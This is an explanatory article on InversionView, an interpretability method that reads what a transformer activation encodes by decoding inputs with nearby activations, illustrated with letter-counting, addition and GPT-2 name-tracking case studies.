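# InversionView: reading what a neural activation encodes by generating inputs that match it

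## What it means for an activation to encode something

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for finding out what information a neural network holds in one of its internal vectors. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. InversionView interprets a vector by collecting other inputs that produce nearly the same one and looking at what those inputs have in common.

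Xinting Huang, Madhur Panwar, Navin Goyal and Michael Hahn posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2024. That summer they gave a talk on it at the Mechanistic Interpretability workshop of ICML, a large machine learning conference, and won second prize, according to Saarland University's *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024). Later that year they presented it in the main track of NeurIPS, another leading conference in the field.

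### Where activations come from

The networks in the paper are all transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, in small models built for one task, single characters. It gives each token a starting vector by adding a vector for the token itself to a vector for its position. As *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) explains, this sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector for each token that the rest of the network updates.

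The updates come from a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which all compute something from the residual stream and add the result back to it. A head moves information between tokens by taking a weighted blend of information from the current token and earlier ones and adding it to the current token's vector. An MLP works on one token's vector at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the stream of a single token, where an MLP can then combine them into a representation of the bridge. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, which determine its prediction of the next token (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*,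 2025).

An activation is the vector that the network computes for one token at one place, called the activation site. The site could be the output of a particular attention head or the residual stream after a particular layer. InversionView examines one such vector at a time.

Researchers already had several ways to study activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a supervised probe as a linear classifier or shallow network that learns to predict a specific feature from activations. Probing requires a hypothesis and labelled examples, and its result is an accuracy score. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that another input produces at the same site, then measures how the model's output changes. The experimenter has to design the other input so that it differs in the aspect under test. Direct logit attribution requires no hypothesis, labelled examples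 or specially designed input. It projects a component's output onto the vocabulary to show which tokens the component promotes or suppresses. Huang and colleagues argue that it suits only components that act directly on the final output, because a vector that acts through a later head need not resemble any word.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is trained on a large collection of activations to rebuild each one from a few features. It needs no labels. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it can extract millions of features. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the inputs that activate it.

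InversionView needs no hypothesis in advance, but it does need a set of valid inputs and a second model, the decoder, which learns to generate candidate inputs from an activation. The method produces a list of inputs, and a person has to say what they share. The approach has precedents in computer vision. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) searched for images whose representation matched that of a given photograph and found several that were practically equivalent for the network. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to do the inverting.

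### From equal vectors to near ones

Suppose that at some activation site, every sentence about John produces the same vector, and sentences about anyone else produce different vectors. Someone who sees only that vector can conclude that the subject is John, but can't infer the verb, the object or the length of the sentence, since these vary among the inputs that produce it. The vector therefore encodes only "the subject is John". Huang and colleagues generalize this idea. They hold that the set of inputs that produce an activation embodies its information, so saying in words what the activation encodes means describing that set.

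Taken literally, the rule fails on real networks, because different inputs almost never give exactly the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard decoder-only transformers, after random initialisation and any finite number of training steps, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. An exact match on that vector would therefore return only the original prompt, and the activation would "encode" every detail of it.

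The theorem is about the final vector at the last token, so it does not directly cover the output of a single head. But Huang and colleagues see a similar problem with head outputs. If a head gives an earlier token an attention weight of 0.0001, that token still slightly affects the output, and an exact match would have to reproduce that effect.

So they allow some slack. Call the network under study the probed model, the input of interest the query input, and the activation that it produces at the chosen site the query activation. The ε-preimage of the query activation is

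$$B_{z^q,f,\varepsilon}=\{\,x\in\mathcal{X} : D(f(x),z^q)\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

Here $z^q$ is the query activation, $x$ is a candidate input, and $f(x)$ is the activation that the probed model computes for $x$ at the same site. $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of valid inputs, such as all sums of two three-digit numbers written in a fixed format. $D$ measures the distance between two vectors, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance that counts as a match. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the exact version.

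The symbol $f$ does not specify which token's activation to use. An input of ten tokens has ten activations at the same site, but the formula compares only one of them with the query activation. Huang and colleagues use the nearest one. It usually comes from the token that plays the same role in its sequence as the query token does in its own, even when the two tokens are at different positions.

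The choice of $\mathcal{X}$ matters because the ε-preimage cannot reveal whether an activation encodes a property that every valid input has. For one head in GPT-2, the samples suggested almost no information. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the head registers that a sentence mentions two names and repeats one of them, which was true of every input in their $\mathcal{X}$. Any reading of an activation is therefore relative to the kind of inputs in $\mathcal{X}$.

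The threshold ε controls how specific the reading is. Raising ε can only add inputs to the set, so anything true of every input in the larger set is also true of every input in the smaller one. A higher threshold can therefore make a reading vaguer but cannot make it contradict the stricter one. Huang and colleagues studied one head in a model that adds three-digit numbers, using 550 + 737 as the query input. With ε below 0.009, the reading is that the first number starts with 5 and the second with 7. A slightly higher ε lets in sums such as 710 + 571, so the reading no longer specifies which number starts with which digit. At a still higher ε, the reading is only that one of the numbers starts with 5.

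InversionView chooses ε after looking at how the distances are distributed, and revises it if the resulting algorithm looks implausible. This is sensible, but it leaves a good deal to judgment, and a claim about what an activation encodes is hard to assess without knowing the ε, $D$ and $\mathcal{X}$ used.

### Two measures of distance

Huang and colleagues use two versions of $D$. Normalized Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the vectors, divided by the length of the query activation:

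$$D_{\text{euc}}(z,z^q)=\frac{\lVert z-z^q\rVert_2}{\lVert z^q\rVert_2}$$

The division makes thresholds comparable between sites with large vectors and sites with small ones. Cosine distance looks only at the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$D_{\text{cos}}(z,z^q)=1-\frac{z\cdot z^q}{\lVert z\rVert_2\,\lVert z^q\rVert_2}$$

Take the query activation (3, 4), whose length is 5, and let ε be 0.1.

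| Candidate activation | Normalized Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4.4) | 0.4 / 5 = 0.08, inside | 0.001, inside |
| (4, 4) | 1 / 5 = 0.2, outside | 0.010, inside |
| (6, 8) | 5 / 5 = 1, outside | 0, inside |

The vector (6, 8) points in the same direction as the query activation but is twice as long, so cosine distance cannot distinguish the two. The middle row shows why thresholds need care. A cosine distance of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, which is far more permissive than a normalized Euclidean distance of 0.1.

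Huang and colleagues used the Euclidean measure for two small models, with activations of 32 and 64 numbers. For GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, they switched to cosine distance because the Euclidean measure at ε = 0.1 often left very few samples inside the ε-preimage, or none. They suspect that the higher dimension caused this. They reached the same interpretations using the Euclidean measure with ε = 0.4. Cosine distance leaves out any information a network stores in the length of a vector.

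### Differences that later layers notice

Both measures weight every dimension equally, but the rest of the network may not. If the query activation had a third number, making it (3, 4, 0.1), its normalized Euclidean distance from (3, 4, −0.1) would be 0.04 and its cosine distance would be below 0.001, so the second vector would fall inside the ε-preimage by either measure. A later head that reads only the third number would receive opposite signs from two inputs that the method presents as equivalent, and a person studying the samples would miss the only information this head uses.

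The ε-preimage can also be too narrow, which leads the person to credit the activation with detail that has no effect. If no later component uses the third number, then (3, 4, 1.1) is effectively identical to the query activation, but its Euclidean distance of 0.2 puts it outside the threshold.

Heads normally have such narrow inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that each head has low rank, so it can read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream. The same paper finds that the subspaces read by heads within one layer overlap about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less. If this weak effect holds up, no single reweighting of the dimensions would suit every head, and a better $D$ would have to depend on which later component is being considered.

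Huang and colleagues list this problem among the method's limitations and leave it to future work. Two of them returned to it a year later. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) explain that when activations are much larger in one subspace than in another, the similarity of the whole vectors depends mainly on the larger one, and the ε-preimage shows only what that subspace encodes. This sometimes gives the right overall picture, but it may not in the residual stream, where a subspace with small activations can dominate what certain heads do. They add that if a vector encodes both the current token and its position, only inputs with the same token at the same position will match, and these can be hard to find. Their remedy is to split the space into subspaces and look for the ε-preimage inside each. Until someone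 does that for a given model, readings of the residual stream probably deserve more suspicion than readings of a single head's output, which tends to encode fewer things at once.

### Information present and information used

A network can also carry information that it never uses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that, under a very mild assumption, the contextual word vectors of a model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. If "encodes" meant only that somebody could in principle recover the property, these vectors would encode everything about the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's stricter standard, under which a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform its task.

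The threshold partly meets that standard. It excludes information that barely changes the activation, and Huang and colleagues advise setting ε according to how large a difference the model is likely to be able to read. But a later layer with large weights can amplify a small difference, and the model may not read a large one. Distance alone can't show which information the model reads, so they also use activation patching.

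The samples nearest to an activation can give a misleading impression of what it encodes. InversionView gives an example from the addition model, using the residual stream at the plus sign after the first layer. With 982 + 347 as the query input, the nearest samples all began with the digits 98, which suggests that the activation encodes the first two digits. But across all possible inputs, no two activations at this site are more than 0.0184 apart. At ε = 0.1 the ε-preimage therefore contains every valid input, so the activation is interpreted as encoding nothing usable. As a check, replacing the activation with its average over the test set barely changed the model's predictions. The KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, stayed below one in a million for every answer position tested.

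Replacing a whole activation can show that the network uses something in it, but not what. To tie the effect to a particular reading, one has to take the replacement from an input that differs in the relevant property and as little else as possible. In the addition model, for example, Huang and colleagues change only the hundreds digits of the two numbers. Patching could also test the distance measure $D$. If replacing the query activation with that of another input in its ε-preimage changes the output, some later component uses a difference that $D$ treated as negligible.

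Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for interpretability in general, between methods that only describe a network's internals and methods that intervene on them. In their account, a probe shows what a researcher can decode from an activation, and becomes mechanistic only when the researcher uses the direction it found to intervene on the model. By that standard, InversionView on its own is descriptive. A researcher can use it to decide what to patch for, but needs the patching to support the claim that the network uses the information.

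## Training the decoder, drawing samples and checking them

Researchers need an interpretation of an activation before they can test it by patching, and they form one by finding inputs in the ε-preimage. The addition model has only 900 × 900 = 810,000 valid problems, so they can run them all and keep those whose activations are close enough to the one being studied. This is infeasible for sentences, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. Instead, the decoder proposes candidates, and the probed model processes only those.

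Huang and colleagues trained one decoder for each of the four models they probed. Two are small single-task transformers, one for adding three-digit numbers and the other for counting how often a given letter occurs in a string. The third is GPT-2 small, probed on the name task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The fourth is the larger GPT-2 XL, probed on factual recall, such as naming the company behind a product.

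### Collecting the training data

Huang and colleagues first ran valid inputs through the probed model and stored its activations. Each training example consists of an activation, the site it came from and the input that produced it. A single input can supply many examples. An addition problem with a three-digit answer has 13 tokens, and the decoder for that model covers 13 sites, so the problem yields 169 activations. They sampled activations at random to get 100 million examples each for addition and counting, 20 million for the name task and 32 million for factual recall. They trained each decoder for one pass over its examples.

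In GPT-2 XL, many attention heads in the upper layers often put nearly all their attention on the marker that opens every text, and their output then carries no information. Early trials showed that training on such outputs makes the decoder more likely to ignore the activation. For each head, Huang and colleagues therefore trained the decoder only on sentences where the head gave that marker less than 60% of its attention.

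### How the decoder reads an activation

The decoder is a small language model with one extra source of information. It first joins the activation $z$ to a site embedding $e_{\text{site}}$, a learned vector that identifies where the activation came from. The joined vector then passes through six MLP layers, each of which adds its output to what it received:

$$z^{(0)}=[\,z;\,e_{\text{site}}\,],\qquad z^{(p+1)}=z^{(p)}+\mathrm{MLP}_p\big(\mathrm{LN}(z^{(p)})\big)$$

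LN stands for layer normalization, which rescales a vector's entries to a standard mean and spread. In the addition decoder, the joined vector has 32 + 13 = 45 entries, because the site embedding has as many entries as there are sites.

The rest of the decoder is an ordinary transformer with two layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers. Each layer has its own linear map that converts the processed activation to this width. The converted vector is placed before the text generated so far, as if it were another token, so every attention head can use it when the decoder chooses the next token.

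Huang and colleagues began with a separate decoder for every site, but this became impractical with many sites. The site embedding lets one decoder handle all of them. They also tried feeding in the activation through additional attention layers and found no significant difference, so the way it is fed in probably matters little. Training took four to six hours on two A100 GPUs for each of the three smaller tasks. For factual recall, they replaced the two-layer transformer with the pretrained 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, because generating other Canadian subjects requires information about which subjects are Canadian. Training this decoder took just under a day on four GPUs.

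Training minimizes the usual language-modeling loss,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},\,z,\,s)$$

where $x_t$ is the input's token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $s$ is the site. The decoder therefore learns to reproduce the exact input behind an activation. Neither the distance $D$ nor the threshold ε appears in the loss.

### Drawing samples that spread out

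The decoder's samples should cover the whole ε-preimage, but a perfect decoder would generate only inputs that produce exactly the query activation (the ε-preimage for ε = 0). Real decoders are less precise and usually generate near neighbors of the query input, but their samples still cluster too tightly to cover the whole ε-preimage.

Huang and colleagues spread them out in two ways. They raise the temperature τ, a number that divides the decoder's logits before they become probabilities, so that a value above 1 gives unlikely tokens a better chance. They also add random noise to the query activation before giving it to the decoder:

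$$\tilde z = z^q+\eta\cdot\mathrm{std}(z^q)\cdot n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Here $\mathrm{std}(z^q)$ is the standard deviation of the activation's entries, and η is usually 0.1. If those entries average close to zero, this noise moves the vector by about a tenth of its length, which roughly equals the threshold ε = 0.1 for normalized Euclidean distance.

InversionView's automatic procedure tries several temperatures between 0.5 and 2, with and without noise, and draws about 250 samples at each setting. After measuring all the distances, it picks 100 samples to display, aiming for 60% to 80% of them to lie inside the ε-preimage. Because this proportion results from the selection, it doesn't measure how good the decoder is.

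### Measuring the samples

The procedure then runs every sample through the probed model to compute its actual activation at the site. The decoder doesn't mark which token's activation should match the original, so the procedure measures the distance from the original activation at every token and keeps the smallest.

The token with the nearest activation sometimes differs from the query token. For one GPT-2 head with a query activation from the word "to", the closest match in some samples was at "gave". A recipient's name can follow either word, and the match showed that the head copies the name in both places. In the counting model, one head's output at the target letter is almost identical to its output at the colon that follows, so choosing the nearest match sometimes picked the letter when the colon was of interest. Huang and colleagues fixed the position by hand in such cases.

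Samples can also contain mistakes. The counting decoder sometimes ends a string with the wrong count, and the factual recall decoder generates many false statements. A wrong count doesn't affect an activation taken at the colon, because the count comes after the colon and a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. But anyone reading the samples should count the letters and ignore the printed answer.

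### Reading the samples and setting ε

The reader looks for something that all the inside samples share and the outside samples lack. The outside samples show which changes move the activation too far. One query is not enough, and Huang and colleagues based their readings on dozens of inputs.

The distances themselves often suggest where to put ε. In the example of 550 + 737, the published samples fall into clumps:

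| Distance from the query activation | First digits of the two numbers |
|---|---|
| 0.000 | 5 and 7, in that order |
| 0.009 | 7 and 5 |
| 0.073 | 5 and 6, in either order |
| 0.102 to 0.146 | 5 and some other digit, or two 5s |
| 0.383 and above | no 5 |

The standard setting for this model, ε = 0.1, falls in the narrow gap between 0.073 and 0.102 and would give the odd reading "a 5 with either a 6 or a 7". A round number is convenient for comparing sites, but a reading is easier to defend when ε is in a wide gap.

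Changing the threshold sometimes changes the kind of information an activation appears to encode. For a second-layer head with the query 920 + 878, the nearest samples all have 2 and 7 as their tens digits. At a threshold of ε = 0.1, the tens digits still add up to 9, but they include other pairs, such as 3 and 6 or 1 and 8. Whether this head encodes two digits or their sum depends on how small a difference the next layer can use, which can't be determined from the samples.

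Looking only at the nearest samples can produce a false reading. In 982 + 347, the activation at the plus sign seemed to encode the digits 98 until Huang and colleagues sampled more widely and found numbers beginning with 18, 40 and 88 whose activations were all within 0.01 of the query activation.

InversionView's displays also shade each token by how much the activation raised its probability in the decoder. This shading can highlight the wrong token. If an activation encodes the first digit of the answer, the shading tends to fall on the second number in the sum. This happens because the decoder generates from left to right, and the first number and the start of the answer largely determine how the second number must begin. The shading can suggest where to look, but the distances are better evidence.

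### What the samples might leave out

Measuring every sample ensures correctness, because an input counts as a member of the ε-preimage only if its activation is close enough. Completeness is harder to establish, because the decoder may miss some of the inputs that belong. Suppose a head encodes 5 and 7 but not their order, and its decoder never generates a problem with the 7 first. Every sample would pass the distance check, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the head encodes the order.

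Huang and colleagues tested this directly on the addition model. For eight random query activations, they calculated the probability that the decoder would generate each of the 810,000 problems and compared it with the problem's distance from the query. No problem close to the query had an unusually low probability. With plain sampling, problems near the edge of the ε-preimage could be quite unlikely, but raising the temperature or adding noise evened out the probabilities.

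This is good evidence for those eight activations, but it comes from a model with a tiny set of inputs and from the decoder that matched its query activations most often. It also concerns probabilities, whereas a person sees a limited number of samples. If a group of inputs makes up 1% of the decoder's inside samples and a person sees 70 inside samples, the chance that none comes from that group is 0.99⁷⁰, or about one half.

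For models with too many inputs to enumerate, Huang and colleagues argue that training should correct a decoder that systematically leaves out some inputs, because its loss on them would be high. But a low loss doesn't guarantee completeness. The loss on an input $x$ depends on how probable the decoder makes $x$ given $x$'s own activation, while completeness depends on how probable it makes $x$ given the query activation, which is near but not identical. A decoder precise enough to tell the two activations apart could have a very low loss and still never generate $x$ for the query. Training may also fail to correct the omission of rare inputs, since they contribute little to the average loss.

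Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, narrow this gap by adding noise to the activations during training as well. With noise of density $k$, Bayes' rule gives the ideal decoder's distribution for a noisy vector $y$:

$$p(x\mid y)\;\propto\;p(x)\,k\big(y-f(x)\big)$$

Such a decoder gives some probability to every input whose activation lies near $y$, so the loss really does penalize leaving neighbors out.

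Training a generator directly to match activations does not by itself ensure varied samples. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) reward a language model for text whose activation points in a given direction. On their diversity measure, eight of its texts for one sparse autoencoder feature amount to about 2.2 distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for passages found by searching a corpus. They attribute the low diversity to the reward, which favors the single best match and has no term for variety.

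When enumeration is impossible, researchers can write possible counterexamples by hand. If the hypothesis is that every input in the ε-preimage has some property, they write inputs without it and measure how far the resulting activations are from the original. In one addition problem, a head attended almost entirely to a single tens digit, an 8, yet the samples suggested that it also encoded a rough range for the other tens digit. Huang and colleagues wrote problems with that other digit outside the range, and their activations were far from the original. The head would have attended differently to such digits, so its lack of attention to the other digit carried information about that digit's range.

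In InversionView's experiments, counterexamples always fell outside the ε-preimage. This makes the reading more credible but doesn't prove it, since a single counterexample inside would refute it. The test doesn't use the decoder, so it can catch inputs the decoder fails to generate, though it can still miss a group the researcher never thought of. Where inputs follow a template, a short program could generate thousands of counterexamples, which seems a better safeguard than writing a few by hand.

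### How often the samples match

During training, Huang and colleagues tracked the in-preimage rate as a rough measure of the decoder's quality. The final averages across sites were:

| Task | Sites served by the decoder | Training examples | In-preimage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13 | 100 million | 88.6% |
| Counting | 9 | 100 million | 67.7% |
| Name task | 157 | 20 million | 58.0% |
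| Factual recall | 25 | 32 million | 36.0% |

All four rates use temperature 1, normalized Euclidean distance and ε = 0.1. For the two GPT-2 models, this criterion is stricter than the one used for the actual readings, which relied on cosine distance, with ε = 0.25 for factual recall. The stricter criterion partly explains these models' lower rates. The name-task decoder was also trained on only about 130,000 examples per site, compared with nearly 8 million for addition.

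When few of the decoder's samples pass the distance check, the main effect is wasted computing time, because the check removes the misses. A high pass rate doesn't prove that the samples cover all the matching inputs, since a decoder that always returned the query input would score 100%.

The rate at a single site can also be much higher than the average. When Luo and colleagues ran InversionView on the name task, an average of 10.2% of samples fell outside the ε-preimage, but for the worst head 60.5% did. Their average does not contradict the 58.0% in the table, because they looked only at head outputs at the final token and probably used cosine distance. Anyone relying on a reading of one head needs the rate for that head.

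With factual recall, few samples fell within a cosine distance of 0.1, so Huang and colleagues widened the threshold to 0.25 to get enough. They could not tell whether close neighbors were scarce or the decoder was failing to find them. Scarcity is plausible in some cases. For example, if an activation encodes both "related to Amazon" and "related to audio", very few subjects in the data fit. Either way, the wider threshold makes these readings less precise.

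### Asking a language model to summarize

Reading samples for dozens of sites is slow, so in 2024 Huang and colleagues tried having Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, do it. They explained the task in the prompt and included three worked examples. They then gave Claude five query inputs from one site of the addition model, with up to 20 inside samples for each, and asked what information the site encodes. Claude had trouble lining up digits in plain strings, but labeling each digit with its place largely fixed this.

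Claude's summaries almost always included the main information the researchers had found. They were also wordy and contained some spurious claims, usually near the bottom of the list. Repeating a prompt could change the less important conclusions. Claude would also write that a pattern "always" held when one of the samples it was given broke it, despite repeated instructions that a pattern had to fit every sample.

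Claude 3 Opus is several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer such errors. In any case, there is a simpler way to check a claim that uses the word "always". Luo and colleagues turn a proposed reading into a function that labels each input, then calculate how often the samples have the same label as the query input. For a claim about digits, this takes a few lines of code and finds every exception among the samples.

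## Three case studies: counting letters, adding numbers and tracking names

In 2024, Huang and colleagues used InversionView to work out how the counting model, the addition model and GPT-2 small do their tasks. For counting and addition, it is clear what information a correct answer requires, and patching can test whether the model uses the information that the samples suggest. Other researchers had already worked out which heads in GPT-2 small matter for the name task, so Huang and colleagues could compare their readings with those findings.

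### Counting letters

The counting model receives strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and predicts how many times the letter after the bar, the target letter, occurs before the bar, which is 8 in this example. Every string mixes three letters, each occurring one to nine times. The model has two layers with one attention head each, and it gets 99.53% of the test strings right.

In the first layer, the head at the target letter attends to the earlier copies of that letter. This suggests the counting happens there, but an attention pattern doesn't show whether the head's output contains a count, a set of positions or only the identity of the letter. The samples are more specific. In one example, the target letter g occurred three times. Before the first MLP, all the inside samples also had g as their target letter, but some contained four g's, and two of these were closer to the query activation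 than a string with three. After the MLP, only strings with three g's remained inside.

In another example, the MLP makes the encoded count more precise. The query string contained seven a's. Before the MLP, the nearest sample with eight a's was 0.065 away, within the threshold of 0.1. After the MLP, the nearest sample with any count other than seven was 0.158 away, outside the threshold.

The head in the second layer then copies information from the target letter to the colon, where the model makes its prediction. At the colon, the samples for the string with three g's still had a count of three, but the target letter could now be c or m. The model has kept the count and mostly dropped the letter, which is no longer needed for the prediction. Some trace of the letter remains, since the nearest samples for a string with five m's all had m or t as their target letter, and other letters appeared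 only slightly further out.

To test this account, Huang and colleagues paired each string with a contrast string that differed by one letter before the bar and so had a different count. They ran the model on the original string while replacing head outputs with those from the contrast string, and measured how far the logits shifted from the original count to the new one. They added the replacements one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place, and credited each with the extra shift it caused.

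They did this in both directions. When they started from the first layer, replacing the head output at the target letter caused the whole shift, and then replacing the second-layer output at the colon added almost nothing. When they started from the second layer, replacing the output at the colon caused the whole shift, and then replacing the output at the target letter added nothing.

A single chain, in which the first head affects the answer only through the second, explains both results. If the two heads contributed independently, replacing each head's output would cause its own share of the shift, whichever was replaced first. If the first head also affected the answer by a route that bypassed the second, replacing the first head's output would still have an effect after the second head's output had changed.

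This first account was incomplete, because changing one letter leaves the length of a string unchanged. When Huang and colleagues instead used random strings with a different count as contrasts, they found that the vectors that encode token positions also affect the answer. Length is a useful clue to the count. A string of three letters must contain each letter once, and a string of 27 must contain each nine times. If the three counts vary independently, the correlation between any one of them and the length is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

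The samples also contained evidence of this, since the inside samples for the second head at the colon roughly matched the query string in length as well as in count. Two other sources make smaller contributions. At the colon, the first-layer head attends equally to all earlier tokens and vaguely estimates the length and each letter's count. At the bar, the same head sometimes picks out one letter and estimates its count, which the second layer uses if that letter is the target.

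The original experiment correctly identified how the model distinguishes strings that differ by one letter. But patching can only detect the use of information that differs between the two inputs, so one kind of contrast is rarely enough.

### Adding three-digit numbers

The addition model has two layers with four heads each and gets 98.01% of the test problems right. It writes the answer from left to right, so at the equals sign it must produce the first digit before computing the others. That digit depends on the two hundreds digits and on whether the tens digits produce a carry.

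Three of the four first-layer heads at the equals sign each encode one or both hundreds digits, and together they always cover both. The fourth head encodes the tens digits. In one problem, the hundreds digits were 6 and 8 and the tens digits were 1 and 6. The samples for the tens head had tens digits equal or close to 1 and 6. After the model added all four heads' outputs to the residual stream, the samples still had 6 and 8 as their hundreds digits, in either order, but their tens digits could vary as long as the carry stayed the same. The second layer mostly passes this information on.

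This account leaves out the ones digits, which sometimes affect the first digit of the sum. In 345 + 257 = 602, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and the tens digits to 9, which is not enough for a carry. But the ones digits add up to 12, and their carry raises the tens to 10, which raises the first digit to 6. In 345 + 252 = 597, the hundreds and tens digits are the same, but the first digit of the sum is 5. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens digits can't distinguish these two problems.

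All the model's errors occur when the tens digits add up to 9. Its accuracy on these test problems is 80.06%, compared with the 50% that Huang and colleagues give as chance. (A model that always assumed no carry from the ones digits would score 55%, since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce a carry.) These problems make up a tenth of the total, so an error rate of 19.94% on them gives about 2% overall, which matches the 1.99% observed.

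The model must therefore get some information about the ones digits. Memorization can't explain this result, because accuracy on the same kind of problem was almost identical in the training data, at 80.45%. The samples for two second-layer heads occasionally showed a vague dependence on the ones digits.

#### Separate digits or their sum

The model usually stores the two digits in each place, even though addition only requires their sum. For one head and a problem with 2 and 5 in the hundreds places, the inside samples all had a 2 and a 5 there, and problems with other pairs that add up to 7 were far away. Finding this with probes would have required separate probes for the digits and for the sum.

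Huang and colleagues found that the model stored only the sum of two digits when that sum was 9, as with the tens digits of 920 + 878. They suggest that the model groups these pairs because all of them need the same special treatment, as the ones digits decide whether they produce a carry. In some intermediate cases, the samples had either 2 and 8 or 3 and 7 as their hundreds digits, but no other pair that adds up to 10.

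#### What the attention pattern leaves out

The tens head attended almost entirely to an 8, but it also carried information about the other tens digit. In the samples, that digit was between 4 and 8, so the two always produced a carry. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern would conclude that the head encodes an 8 and would miss the carry, which is needed to compute the sum.

#### Testing the circuits

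For the patching tests, Huang and colleagues changed the digits in one place, such as the hundreds, in both numbers so that the answer digit under study also changed. When they changed the hundreds digits, replacing the outputs of the three hundreds heads affected the first answer digit, but replacing the tens head's output did not. When they changed the tens digits, the tens head became important. One second-layer head passes on the hundreds digits. Replacing its output alone had an effect, but replacing it after the first-layer outputs had changed had no further effect, so this head depends on those outputs.

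For the later digits, the model also has to work out which place it is filling, because answers can have three or four digits. The smallest possible sum is 200, so a first digit of 1 always means a four-digit answer. When the model predicts the second digit, the first digit is the current token, so the first-layer heads already behave differently for the two lengths. When it predicts the third digit, the first layer has to retrieve the first digit, so the difference appears only in the second layer.

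Across the tests for all the answer digits, the largest effect of any head output outside the proposed circuits was 5.92% of the total. It came from a second-layer head involved in predicting the second digit of four-digit answers. These results strongly support the circuits, but the tests for the first answer digit changed only hundreds or tens digits, so they could not measure the influence of the ones digits. The model's accuracy when the tens add up to 9 shows that the ones digits have some influence, but the circuit omits it because it appears inconsistently.

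### Tracking names in GPT-2 small

The name task is called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, assigns a higher probability to the correct name than to the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. At "to", four S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal that steers later heads away from the repeated name. The Name Mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Other heads support these steps, oppose the final answer or take over if the Name Movers fail. When all heads outside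 the circuit were replaced by their average outputs, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. The circuit is still a standard reference, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes it among its tasks.

Huang and colleagues read the outputs of all 26 heads and compared the results with what Wang and colleagues had inferred, mainly from patching. The two sets of results agreed on all but three heads. The comparison was not blind, and Huang and colleagues relied on the earlier work to identify the heads. Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so their account is an imperfect standard for checking the new results.

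Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero), a Name Mover, is the simplest case. For a sentence whose recipient was Justin, every inside sample also had Justin as the recipient, whatever else changed.

Head 7.3, an S-Inhibition head, encodes whether the repeated name is the first or second of the two mentioned, but not the name itself. In one query sentence, Stephanie and Nicole were thinking about going to the hospital, and Stephanie wanted to give a ring to someone. The closest samples had many different names, but the giver was always the first person mentioned. These samples were 0.186 to 0.331 away by normalized Euclidean distance, while samples in which the second person was the giver were at least 0.476 away.

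Wang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with more effort, building six sets of altered sentences to separate two signals from the S-Inhibition heads, one carrying the repeated name and the other its position. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal. InversionView's samples show both signals. Heads 7.3 and 8.6 encode the position, while 7.9 and 8.10 usually encode both. Measuring how much each signal matters still requires the altered sentences.

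#### Comparison with direct logit attribution

Huang and colleagues also applied direct logit attribution to seven heads that encode a name, according to InversionView. Using 1,000 sentences, they checked how often that name was among the 30 tokens each head promoted or suppressed most.

| Head | Information found with InversionView | Name among top 30 promoted | Name among top 30 suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
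| 9.9 | Recipient's name | 99.5% | 0% |
| 7.9 | Repeated name and its position | 0% | 3.2% |
| 8.10 | Repeated name and, usually, its position | 0% | 27.4% |
| 0.1 and 0.10 | Repeated name | 0% | 0% |
| 2.2 | Repeated name, usually | 0% | 0% |
| 4.11 | Repeated name and its position | 0% | 0% |

The name would be even harder to find than the 27.4% for head 8.10 suggests. It was the most suppressed name in only 7.5% of sentences, and in the others a different name would have looked like the better answer.

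Head 9.9 writes directly to the output, so a vector that promotes "Justin" makes the model more likely to predict "Justin". For heads like this, direct logit attribution gives the same interpretation as InversionView without training a decoder. The other heads in the table act mainly through later heads. An S-Inhibition head, for example, changes where the Name Movers attend. A blank result from direct logit attribution is therefore weak evidence about what these heads encode.

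#### Three heads with different readings

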